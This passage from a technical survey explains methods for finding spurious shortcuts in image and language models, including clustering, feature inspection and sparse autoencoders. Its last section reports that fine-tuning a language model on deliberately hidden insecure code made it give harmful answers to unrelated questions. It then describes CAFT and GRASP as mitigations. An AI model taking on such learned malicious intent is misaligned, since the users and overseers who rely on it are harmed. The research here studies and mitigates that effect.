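### How well the search found the artifacts

Once the method has found a shortcut cluster, it looks for similar patches in new images. It compares each patch's key with distinctive patches from the shortcut cluster and ordinary patches from the other cluster, and masks the patch if most of its nearest neighbours are distinctive. Masking raised the model's accuracy on the worst group, and it also provides a check on the search. The table shows how often the method masked at least one patch and how accurate the original two clusters were.

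| Dataset | Artifact | Clustering accuracy | Images masked, artifact present | Images masked, artifact absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, skin photographs | Coloured bandage | 76.0% | 89.6% | 5.0% |
| Knee X-rays | Letter marker | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet-W, cartons and storage chests | Chinese watermark | 91.6% | 86.0% | 8.5% |

The ISIC row suggests that the patches matter more than the clusters. About a quarter of the training and validation images have a bandage, so putting every image in the "no bandage" cluster would be about 75% accurate on data with those proportions. Yet the later steps separated the two kinds of image well. Kuhn and colleagues inspected 200 of the distinctive patches by hand and found a bandage in all of them. However, masking one patch does not show that the method covered the whole bandage, and they had no labels for the bandages' positions.

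The other two datasets were easier in some respects. The researchers pasted the knee markers in themselves, using cutouts of the same two letters, which probably helps explain the perfect scores. In ImageNet-W, the watermark never occurs on storage chests in the training data, so a cluster of watermarked images would look much like a cluster of cartons, and you can't tell from the clustering accuracy which one the method found. The distinctive patches are better evidence, because they mostly show the Chinese characters.

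CelebA produced the least expected clusters. Kuhn and colleagues expected the distinctive patches to capture gender, but found clothing colours, jewellery and neckties. The supplement to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* shows one cluster centred on men's shirt collars. The researchers used CelebA's 40 labelled attributes, which include neckties and glasses, to confirm that several of these features were spuriously correlated with the class. When they masked one of these features, the model used another.

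The same transformer was over 90% accurate on the worst group in CelebA before any correction. The clusters therefore revealed correlations that caused few mistakes and would have been hard to find by searching the model's errors.

### GEORGE: clusters within each class

Sohoni and colleagues introduced GEORGE, an early activation clustering method that later work on slices often uses for comparison. It trains an ordinary classifier, then clusters the activations within each class so that differences between classes don't dominate the result. It then trains a second model to do well on the cluster with the highest loss.

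GEORGE forms clusters without directly using the mistakes, but it can use the component of the activations perpendicular to the decision boundary as an extra coordinate. Groups with different error rates should differ in that direction.

Standard k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Sohoni and colleagues therefore divided the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and filtered out the spurious ones. They used the silhouette score, which compares a sample's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, to choose the number of clusters. Kuhn and colleagues saw no benefit from extra clusters in their method.

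The table shows how well the best-matching cluster captured each of several known groups. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that the cluster contains.

| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
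| Blond men in CelebA | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The clusters contained most of each small group, but also many other images. On Waterbirds, the ordinary classifier was 97.3% accurate overall, 76.8% on GEORGE's worst cluster and 63.3% on the true worst group. Someone without group labels could still have used the clusters to detect a problem that overall accuracy didn't show, but they would have underestimated it.

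In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split the benign lesions without patches into two groups that had not been specified in advance. In one cluster, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 on all images, 0.922 when the benign images had no patches, and 0.875 on the biopsy group. The patches are an artifact that made benign images easy to recognise, while the biopsy cases are difficult even for doctors.

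### Domino: adding the mistakes

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's mistakes as an input to the clustering. It first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate, pretrained encoder. The encoder is CLIP, which learned from image-caption pairs to place matching images and text close together, or a similar encoder for medical data.

Domino then fits a mixture model similar to the one PCX uses for relevance scores. Each slice has its own typical embeddings, true labels and predictions. The method adjusts the slices to maximise

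Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of samples in slice *j*, zᵢ is the embedding of sample *i*, yᵢ is its true label, and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. At γ = 0, the method groups images only by appearance. A larger γ favours slices whose members share the same kind of mistake.

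For example, suppose a landbird that the model has misclassified as a waterbird could belong to either of two equally large slices. Both consist mainly of landbirds. The model classifies 90% of the birds in slice A as waterbirds, but only 10% of those in slice B. If the image's embedding is 100 times as likely in slice B as in slice A, the odds of A against B are 9^γ to 100. The method assigns the image to A with a probability of 1% at γ = 0, 8% at γ = 1 and 88% at γ = 3. With a high γ, a slice can therefore contain images that look quite different from one another.

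Domino describes a slice by averaging the embeddings of its examples, subtracting the average embedding for the most common class, and finding the phrase whose text embedding best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created three kinds of slice: rare subclasses, groups in which a spurious correlation fails, and groups with many wrong labels. Domino identified the right slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

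The mixture model did less well on spurious correlations than on rare or wrongly labelled slices. On those two kinds of slice in photographs, it achieved a precision at 10 of 0.639, so about six of the ten images it most strongly assigned to a slice belonged there. This was about twice the score of the next-best method. On correlation slices, simply grouping samples by true label and predicted label worked better. For example, this puts all the landbirds that the classifier called waterbirds in one group. It may work better because a strong shortcut causes the same kind of mistake on samples that conflict with it, so further clustering adds little. A reviewer looking for an artifact could start with these simple groups before trying a mixture model.

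### CB-SLICE: clustering the reasons for mistakes

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, which has more readable internals. The model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "water background" or "black wing", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A wrong class must therefore come from wrong concept predictions or from the way the model combines them.

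CB-SLICE takes only the validation samples that the model gets wrong. It measures how much each concept matters by setting the concept to absent and then to present:

T = (1 − c) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + c · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here *c* is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the original class prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent or present. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

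Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a water background and 80% to the label "waterbird". Removing the water lowers the waterbird probability to 20%, a divergence of 1.2 bits. Setting the probability of water to 100% raises the waterbird probability to 85%, a divergence of 0.01 bits. The score is then 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.13 bits. A concept that never changed the prediction would score zero.

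CB-SLICE keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters samples by the log-odds of those concepts. Two additional terms in the training objective favour slices whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. CB-SLICE explains a slice by listing the concepts that would most change a sample's membership.

Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with known problem groups. In MetaShift, cats are usually indoors and dogs are usually outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits, and 90% of the 1 + 1 images are red. In their version of CelebA, the model predicts a person's sex, and blond hair and heavy make-up are the spurious features. Each cell shows the precision at 10, followed by the share of the whole matching slice that belongs to the known group.

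| Dataset | k-means | GEORGE | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

CB-SLICE produces the purest slices on every dataset. Part of this advantage comes from excluding the samples the model gets right, as Konforti and colleagues point out. If most of a model's mistakes are conflicting samples, a random selection of those mistakes would also have high purity. The comparison doesn't include the simple sorting by label and prediction that outperformed Domino on correlation slices.

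A bigger problem for finding unannotated artifacts is that CB-SLICE could name the spurious feature only because it was already among the datasets' concept labels, which include the bird's background, blond hair, "indoor" and "red". A concept bottleneck model with no concept for rulers could still produce a slice of photographs with rulers, but the explanation would have to use other concepts.

The explanations can help distinguish between causes, though. In some slices, the model predicts all the important concepts correctly and still gets the class wrong. This usually means that the combination of concepts, such as two 1s that aren't red, is rare in the training data. In another slice in MNIST-Sum, the model mistook the digit 3 on the right for a 2, which is an ordinary reading error that involves no artifact.

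### Asking a person while the search runs

All these methods produce slices before anyone reviews them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) involves the annotator earlier. The method trains a small classifier to recognise a slice from a few samples with known membership. It then uses the classifier to select another sample, asks an annotator whether that sample belongs to the slice, and updates the classifier with the answer, repeating these steps until the labelling budget runs out.

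Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on online comments from a toxicity dataset, using activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at once. On a slice called "disagree", which concerns how readers reacted to a comment, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels. A simpler linear classifier needed 1,000 labels to reach 83.0% with the sparse features, and 3,500 to reach 81.0% with the original activations.

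Requesting labels for the samples the classifier was least certain about worked better than choosing varied or random samples. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in each slice share vocabulary. Slices about reactions were harder.

These savings are promising, but accuracy is hard to interpret when most samples lie outside a slice, because always answering "no" can also score well. The experiment also used predefined slices and measured how well the method recognised them, not whether a toxicity classifier did badly on them. To use the method on an unannotated artifact, someone would first have to find the samples it starts from.

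### UNBOX: searching without any samples

Sometimes a developer can send images to a model but can't access its activations or training data. For this case, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches through text descriptions instead of clustering samples.

The search begins with a prompt such as "a picture of a bird". An image generator makes a picture from the prompt, and the classifier gives the picture a probability for the chosen class. One language model suggests changes based on whether the probability is rising or falling and how far it is from the target. A second language model rewrites the prompt, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. The method stores successful prompts and words so that it doesn't lose them later. To find spurious features, it also describes every high-scoring image and counts the descriptions that recur.

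On Waterbirds, this produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which correctly describe the backgrounds. Carnemolla and colleagues then used CLIP to label training images with these descriptions and retrained the classifiers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 88.6% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.0% on CelebA. Training with the true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%. The discovery step requires only output probabilities, but the retraining requires the training data.

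UNBOX has an advantage over heatmaps and clusters because it measures how the classifier responds to generated images. But a generated image can contain several features, so a word may score highly because of something else in the image. The method also struggles with features that are hard to put into words. It failed on ImageNet's howler monkeys, which often appear against dense foliage with subtle textures. A scanner's colour cast or faint noise would probably cause similar trouble. The search is also slow. It takes about 15 seconds per step on two powerful processors, or just over four hours for a class that uses all 1,000 steps.

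### Artifacts without mistakes, and mistakes without artifacts

Activation clustering can find an artifact before it causes any errors. Suppose half the melanoma photographs in a dataset contain a ruler, no benign photograph does, and the model classifies every image correctly. The melanoma images may still form two clusters, one with rulers and one without. CB-SLICE would have nothing to cluster because there are no mistakes. Domino would still run, but the model's predictions would match every label and so give it no information about failures.

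If every melanoma photograph had a ruler, clustering within the class would find no division, just as with heatmaps. Clustering the whole dataset would separate melanoma from benign lesions, but finding the ruler would then require examining what distinguishes the clusters, for example with the patch comparison of Kuhn and colleagues.

Slice discovery, by contrast, concentrates on samples where something has demonstrably gone wrong, so its results are more urgent. But, as with methods that flag individual samples by their loss, the cause may be a rare disease, a wrong label or a badly written digit. Grouping the samples helps only if a reviewer can recognise what they have in common, which may be the absence of an artifact such as a chest drain.

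Some failures don't form clusters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, argue that clusters of embeddings are too crude for tasks such as locating objects, where a mistake may depend on what is next to the object or partly covering it. Their method proposes explanations in words, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A model that handles images and text scores how well each object fits each description, and the method keeps the descriptions for which errors become more common as the fit improves. On a benchmark of object-detection failures, its precision at 10 was 0.73, against 0.63 for the best alternative. The same approach could help with artifacts, since a reviewer who suspects rulers can check whether errors increase as rulers become more visible, though this would miss a ruler that causes no errors.

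### Which encoder to use

Clustering depends on the space in which distance is measured. Developers can use the activations of the model they are testing or embeddings from a separate, pretrained encoder. When Sohoni and colleagues ran GEORGE on CelebA with embeddings from BiT, an encoder pretrained on a large image collection, instead of the classifier's activations, precision for blond men rose from 0.14 to 0.93, while recall fell from 0.88 to 0.68. In a sample of 1,000 blond people that included 60 men, the original cluster would contain about 380 people, 53 of them men, and the BiT cluster would contain 44 people, 41 of them men.

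However, BiT embeddings did worse than the classifier's own activations on the other three datasets. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that task-specific information mattered there. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the comparison also depended on the type of slice. With trained models on photographs, CLIP and BiT embeddings beat the classifier's activations by nearly 15 percentage points in precision at 10, but the gap between CLIP and the classifier was much smaller for correlation slices. A model has to represent a feature it relies on, but it may discard the details that define a rare subclass. The model's own activations are therefore a reasonable first choice for finding shortcuts.

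A separate encoder can show that some images have a watermark, but not whether the classifier uses it. The encoder may also have its own shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in representations learned without labels

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues investigated encoders trained without class labels. The final version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), reported that Clever Hans shortcuts are widespread.

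Their main medical example imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans were available. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 scans from a GitHub collection, 342 with COVID-19 and 193 without. They converted the scans into embeddings with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, and trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 from the embeddings.

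| Test scans | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub scans only | 75.2% | 40% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative scans. The classifier got all 45 negative NIH scans in the test set right, but its false positive rate on the GitHub scans corresponds to misclassifying ten of the 25 negatives.

To see what the encoder had learned, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. BiLRP explains why two images have similar embeddings by dividing the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. For example, if a unit has activations of 3 and 2 in two scans, it adds 3 × 2 = 6 to their similarity. If text contributes 2 of the first scan's activation and all of the second's, the pair of text regions receives 2 × 2 = 4 of the 6. In the two pairs of COVID-positive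 scans that the paper shows, the similarity came from text-like annotations.

The encoder is probably not the only cause of the false positives. All the COVID-positive scans came from GitHub and most of the negative ones from NIH, so a classifier could do well on the combined dataset by recognising the source. An experiment with ordinary photographs better separates the encoder's effect from the dataset's. The researchers trained classifiers on embeddings from three encoders to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers with a logo on every picture, and the fish classifiers only on pictures that included people, with the classes rebalanced. The figures are accuracies in percent.

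| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Only CLIP was clearly sensitive to the logo. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to its training, where text in a picture often helps to match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is a reliable clue. On the fish pictures, all three encoders focused on the people and largely ignored the fish. The differences between encoders support the paper's view that the training method, and not just the data, creates these shortcuts.

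The problem extends to detectors of unusual samples. One simple detector flagged faulty products by comparing their images with images of good ones, with an F1 score of 0.92. But part of its score came from fine pixel noise across the whole image. When the researchers removed this noise by using a better method of shrinking the images, the score fell to 0.80 and the share of faults it missed rose from 4% to 26%. A developer using such a detector to look for artifacts could therefore get a different list after changing the preprocessing.

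Kauffmann and colleagues' results suggest that scans with written annotations would tend to lie close together in PubMedCLIP's embedding space, although they did not cluster the embeddings. Clustering could help a reviewer discover the annotations, but it could also mislead the reviewer, because a cluster made up mostly of COVID-positive scans might seem to reflect the disease when the scans mainly share text. The cluster also would not show that a separately trained classifier had learned to use the text.

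Artifacts that an encoder suppresses are harder to find because they leave no cluster to review. If SimCLR's representation of a picture with people captures little about the fish, it may also leave out a small tag on the fish. Clustering with a second encoder trained differently, as well as with the classifier's own activations, reduces the risk of missing these artifacts. A cluster that appears only in a separate encoder's space would need an insertion test before being treated as a shortcut in the classifier.

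## Searching the model's internal features

Most of the methods so far sort samples and leave a reviewer to work out what each group has in common. Developers can also list what the model's units respond to and look for anything irrelevant to the task. A network that classifies skin photographs should have units for the colours and borders of lesions, but a unit for rulers would be suspicious.

To see what a unit responds to, reviewers usually look at the images that activate it most. They can also look at the images for which the unit has the highest relevance, since selection by relevance is more closely tied to the model's output. A layer can have thousands of units, so reviewers need a way to choose which ones to examine.

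### Grouping units by when the model uses them

Pahde and colleagues get a shortlist from the same relevance scores they used to cluster samples. The scores form a table with one row per image and one column per unit. They compare rows to group similar images, and columns to group units that the model uses on the same images. The distance between two columns is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.

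Suppose the first and third of four melanoma photographs contain a ruler. Unit A has relevance (4, 0, 2, 0) across the four photographs, unit B has (2, 0, 1, 0), and unit C, which responds to the edge of the lesion, has (1, 3, 1, 3). The columns for A and B point in the same direction, so their distance is 0 even though A's scores are twice as high. The distance between A and C is 0.7. On a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, A and B would therefore be close together, away from C.

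In the ResNet50 trained to recognise melanoma, two groups of outlying units responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. The same analysis of other classes found units that responded to light reflections, band-aids and white hairs or lines. The tint would be hard to spot in pixel heatmaps. A doctor would have to judge whether it is a real sign of disease.

### Grouping units by what activates them

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, compare units by how strongly they respond to each other's preferred inputs. For units *i* and *j*, they collect several inputs that strongly activate *i* and record the average activation of both units, which gives a pair of numbers *r*ᵢⱼ. They do the same with the inputs that activate *j*, which gives *r*ⱼᵢ. The distance is

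d = √((1 − cos(rᵢⱼ, rⱼᵢ)) / 2)

For example, if pictures of huskies activate the husky unit at 10 and the malamute unit at 8, and pictures of malamutes do the reverse, the pairs are (10, 8) and (8, 10), and the distance is 0.11. If pictures of huskies and aircraft carriers don't activate each other's units, the pairs are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the distance is 0.71. Another version of the measure replaces each pair with the activations of every unit in the layer.

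The images that strongly activate a unit can be real or synthetic. An algorithm makes a synthetic image by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the unit's activation. Synthetic images help when the training data is unavailable. For instance, one unit in CLIP responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most are misleading about what it detects.

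Bykov and colleagues then run an outlier detector on the distances. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it flagged about 1% of the 512 units in the layer before the output, including one that responded to Chinese characters. When the researchers added random Chinese characters to photographs, this unit's activation separated the altered pictures from the originals with an AUC of 0.94. Its neighbours on the map also responded to the characters. The method found similar units in two other ImageNet networks, but in one of them, a DenseNet-121, it found a detector for Latin text only after the researchers raised the share of flagged units from 1% to 3.5%.

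They also fine-tuned the DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays. The Latin text detector changed little, and its AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. An unexpected unit can therefore come from earlier training data, so finding one doesn't show that the current dataset contains the artifact or that the model uses it for the current task.

An unusual unit can also be legitimate. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, but the other five flagged units seemed to detect rare, natural concepts. How well the method finds outliers also depends on the distance measure. In a test where the outliers were known (ten classes of handwritten digits among 200 classes of photographs), the pairwise distance with real images had an average AUC of 0.90. The version with synthetic images and whole-layer responses, which the researchers used on the ResNet-18, scored 0.76, slightly below the 0.80 of ordinary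 correlation.

### When the artifact is not an outlier

Both methods rely on artifact units being unusual. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can fail if many units respond to the artifact, because those units are then normal for the layer. Pahde and colleagues likewise conclude that dominant artifacts, such as the inserted timestamp in the digestive-tract images and the static noise in the heart recordings, may not show up clearly as outliers, although their detailed results are more mixed.

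| Artifact | Share of the affected class | Map of samples | Map of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static noise, heart recordings | 50% | Coherent group, not an outlier | Outlying group |
| Timestamp, digestive tract | 10% | Clear outlier | Coherent group, not an outlier |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 10% | Clear outlier | No outlier found |

The noise was so common that recordings with it were typical of their class, but the units that detected it still stood out. The timestamp made images atypical, yet its units looked ordinary, which frequency alone can't explain because the timestamp was in only a tenth of the diseased images. Looking at both maps would have exposed either artifact, and a reviewer should examine tight groups near the middle of a map as well as those at the edge. PCX, which describes a class's common patterns of relevance, found both artifacts.

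Brightness is also difficult because the X-rays that most activate a brightness unit look ordinary, perhaps a little pale, and have no object in common. Pahde and colleagues picked out the relevant units only because PCX had already identified them, and even then the example images didn't make the artifact recognisable. The map of units also didn't reveal the brightness artifact in a vision transformer. The units in its last layer are harder to interpret because they can be negative as well as positive, so a larger activation doesn't necessarily mean more of a concept.

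### Why single units mislead

Units do not always correspond one to one with the concepts a model has learned. Several units may represent the same concept, so switching off the most obvious ruler unit could leave others that also detect rulers. One unit may also respond to several unrelated things. If a unit's top examples are eight photographs of moles and two of rulers, a reviewer could easily conclude that it detects only moles.

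This happens partly because networks represent more concepts than they have units. A concept vector avoids this problem because it can combine many units. Developers who have labelled examples of an artifact can compute its vector directly. Without labels, they need a method that generates candidate vectors for a person to inspect.

### Principal components of a class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, look for directions along which the images of one class differ. They multiply each activation in the layer before the output by its weight for the class. The resulting list, *ψ*(*x*), contains every unit's contribution to the class score of image *x*. Principal component analysis of these lists gives directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The contribution of component *l* to the score is

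αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

where *ψ̄* is the class average. Adding up all the components and a constant gives the exact class score. For example, suppose an image differs from the class average by (3, 4) and the first direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 5 and the entries of the direction add up to 1.4, so this component adds 7 to the score. That is the whole difference, since 3 + 4 = 7.

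The researchers applied this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variation and, for each one, changed a plain grey image to increase that component. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. This step needs a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise.

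For each component, a reviewer then looked at the generated image, the five training images with the highest values of *α*, and their heatmaps. The reviewer marked the component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, all five training images contained it, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

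One of them was the bird feeder in the class "hummingbird". A feeder is visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. To test whether the feeder affected predictions, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet networks labelled them "hummingbird". Some of these photographs showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

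The researchers built a dataset of 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They measured how well a network's class probability separated these photographs from real examples of the class. The average AUC was 0.63 for the network used in the search and 0.80 to 0.88 for the newer networks they tested that were trained only on ImageNet. Networks trained on more data generally did better, with AUCs up to 0.94. These figures show that the features transfer between models, but not how often feeders cause mistakes, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified.

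An earlier search of ImageNet inspected the five single units with the highest average contribution to each class. For hummingbirds, these units all highlighted similar images and missed the feeder. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so they cover more varied subsets of the class. But they describe only variation, so if every hummingbird photograph contained much the same feeder, its contribution would be part of the class average and no component would show it. Ranking units by their average contribution could catch that case.

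Principal components also may not match anything a person can name. Pahde and colleagues point out that these methods produce statistical groupings, so no direction is guaranteed to represent the artifact.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features, are another source of directions. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies false alarms by models that monitor construction sites, uses a common version:

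z = TopK(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here *h* is the list of activations, *z* is the list of features, and TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ to make *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder has to describe every image with only a few features, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific.

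Reviewers interpret a feature the same way they interpret a unit, by looking at the images where it is strongest. *BlueGlass* (2025) found a feature for hands in an object detector this way. The detector may have been using hands as a clue to what people were holding. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applies the technique to 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans and uses a language model to name the features. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the original representation's performance on downstream tasks, so a short list of features can contain much of the information a classifier needs.

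*BlueGlass* doesn't show that the detector relies on hands. Choosing which features to read is harder than reading them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects features that are more active, on average, in images with the artifact than in images without it, which requires artifact labels. Developers without labels could look for features associated with a class, but *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that testing thousands of features produces many associations by chance. With 12,288 features and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 600 would pass even if none were linked to the class.

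A correlation between the artifact and the class can also cause an autoencoder to mix the two in one feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. When two features tended to occur together, the autoencoder mixed part of one into its version of the other. If rulers appear mostly in images of melanomas, a feature that seems to represent melanoma could therefore partly represent rulers, and a reviewer might not notice.

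Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to select suspicious features automatically. They use cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but also have fixed weights between features in different layers. They flag a feature if it is strongly connected to a class but rarely active in images of that class. The features they flagged included graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which Neuhaus and colleagues had also found.

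These are only two examples, and the method could mistake a very common artifact for a causal feature, because it labels a feature as causal if it has a strong connection and often occurs with the class. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by combining images from three datasets, but that doesn't help with an artifact that all three share.

### Having a language model read the features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely on what the features mean. They return to the chest drain, which is correlated with a collapsed lung, and make the correlation perfect by using 1,152 training X-rays from CheXpert, 576 with both and 576 with neither. Searching for training mistakes or clustering within a class would probably not find the drain.

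The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the activations of a medical image encoder. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. Here a perfect correlation helps, because it pushes drain features to the top of the list. Real signs of a collapsed lung also rank highly. To tell them apart, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described each feature and scored from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be spurious.

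One prompt asked about tubes, drains, catheters and lines, and 24 features scored at least 8. A second prompt asked more generally for cues that were not evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 did. This second set included features for drains, but also for artifacts that nobody had labelled: the leads of heart monitors, text printed on the image and black borders.

Fel and colleagues then scored 600 X-rays by how strongly the selected features were active. They labeled the top 40% in each class as having the artifact and the bottom 40% as not having it, and discarded the rest. They computed up to eight directions from the differences between these groups and trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on them. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions with the language model's features matched or exceeded the balanced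 result.

This is promising evidence that the method can find an artifact that causes no training mistakes, but the process still used some drain labels. The 600 X-rays included equal numbers with and without drains in each class, and the researchers chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. In the general prompt, they also instructed the model to look for medical equipment. Each test group has only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

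### Unintended features in fine-tuning data

Language models can pick up artifacts from text in a similar way. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They had generated the code by asking another model to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would. When they presented the same code as teaching material, the effect disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned the malicious intent shared by all the samples along with the coding task. A person checking each sample for insecure code could miss that intent, because the dataset was supposed to contain insecure code.

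Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches a model's activations for directions that represent unwanted concepts. One version finds directions by applying principal component analysis to activations on text, and another uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. A person or a language model reads the passages where each direction is most active and selects the unwanted directions. For example, a direction that is most active on threats and insults has no obvious relevance to a coding task.

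During fine-tuning, CAFT removes each selected direction *v* from the activations *h*:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

where *v* has length 1. If *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model then has to learn the task without using that direction.

### Finding the direction in the weight changes

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object that CAFT relies on someone recognising the unwanted concept, and that removing the concept entirely may discard information the task needs. Their method, GRASP, searches the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights.

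GRASP first fine-tunes the model normally with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction Δ*W* to each of several weight matrices. It then splits each correction into simple patterns *uv*ᵀ, each of which reads one direction *v* from the layer's input and writes one direction *u* to its output. GRASP treats the largest pattern as the spurious feature.

The reasoning is that every sample pushes the weights towards the shared feature in the same way, while the task involves many different skills. If 100 samples each push by 1 towards a malicious tone, the pushes add up to 100. If their pushes towards the task are just as strong in total but divide evenly among 25 skills, each skill gets only 4. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the agreement between the largest pattern and the true spurious one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

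1 − 2ρ/√r − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows)

Here *ρ* is the strength of the average push towards the task divided by that of the average push towards the spurious feature, and *r* is the number of task patterns. With *ρ* = 0.25 and *r* = 25, the agreement is at least 0.9 for a large dataset. The guarantee disappears if the spurious feature is weak or the task is simple.

GRASP then discards the correction and fine-tunes the model again, removing the pattern from every gradient *G*, the matrix of proposed weight changes:

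G′ = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

If *G* has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), and *u* and *v* are both (1, 0), only the 5 becomes 0. The model can still use what it had already learned along this pattern, but fine-tuning can't strengthen it.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers asked eight general questions 100 times each and excluded incoherent answers. The task score is the share of code completions with a vulnerability, because the dataset teaches the model to write insecure code. "Labelled direction" uses GRASP's second step with a direction computed from answers that a judge labelled as misaligned or aligned.

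| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
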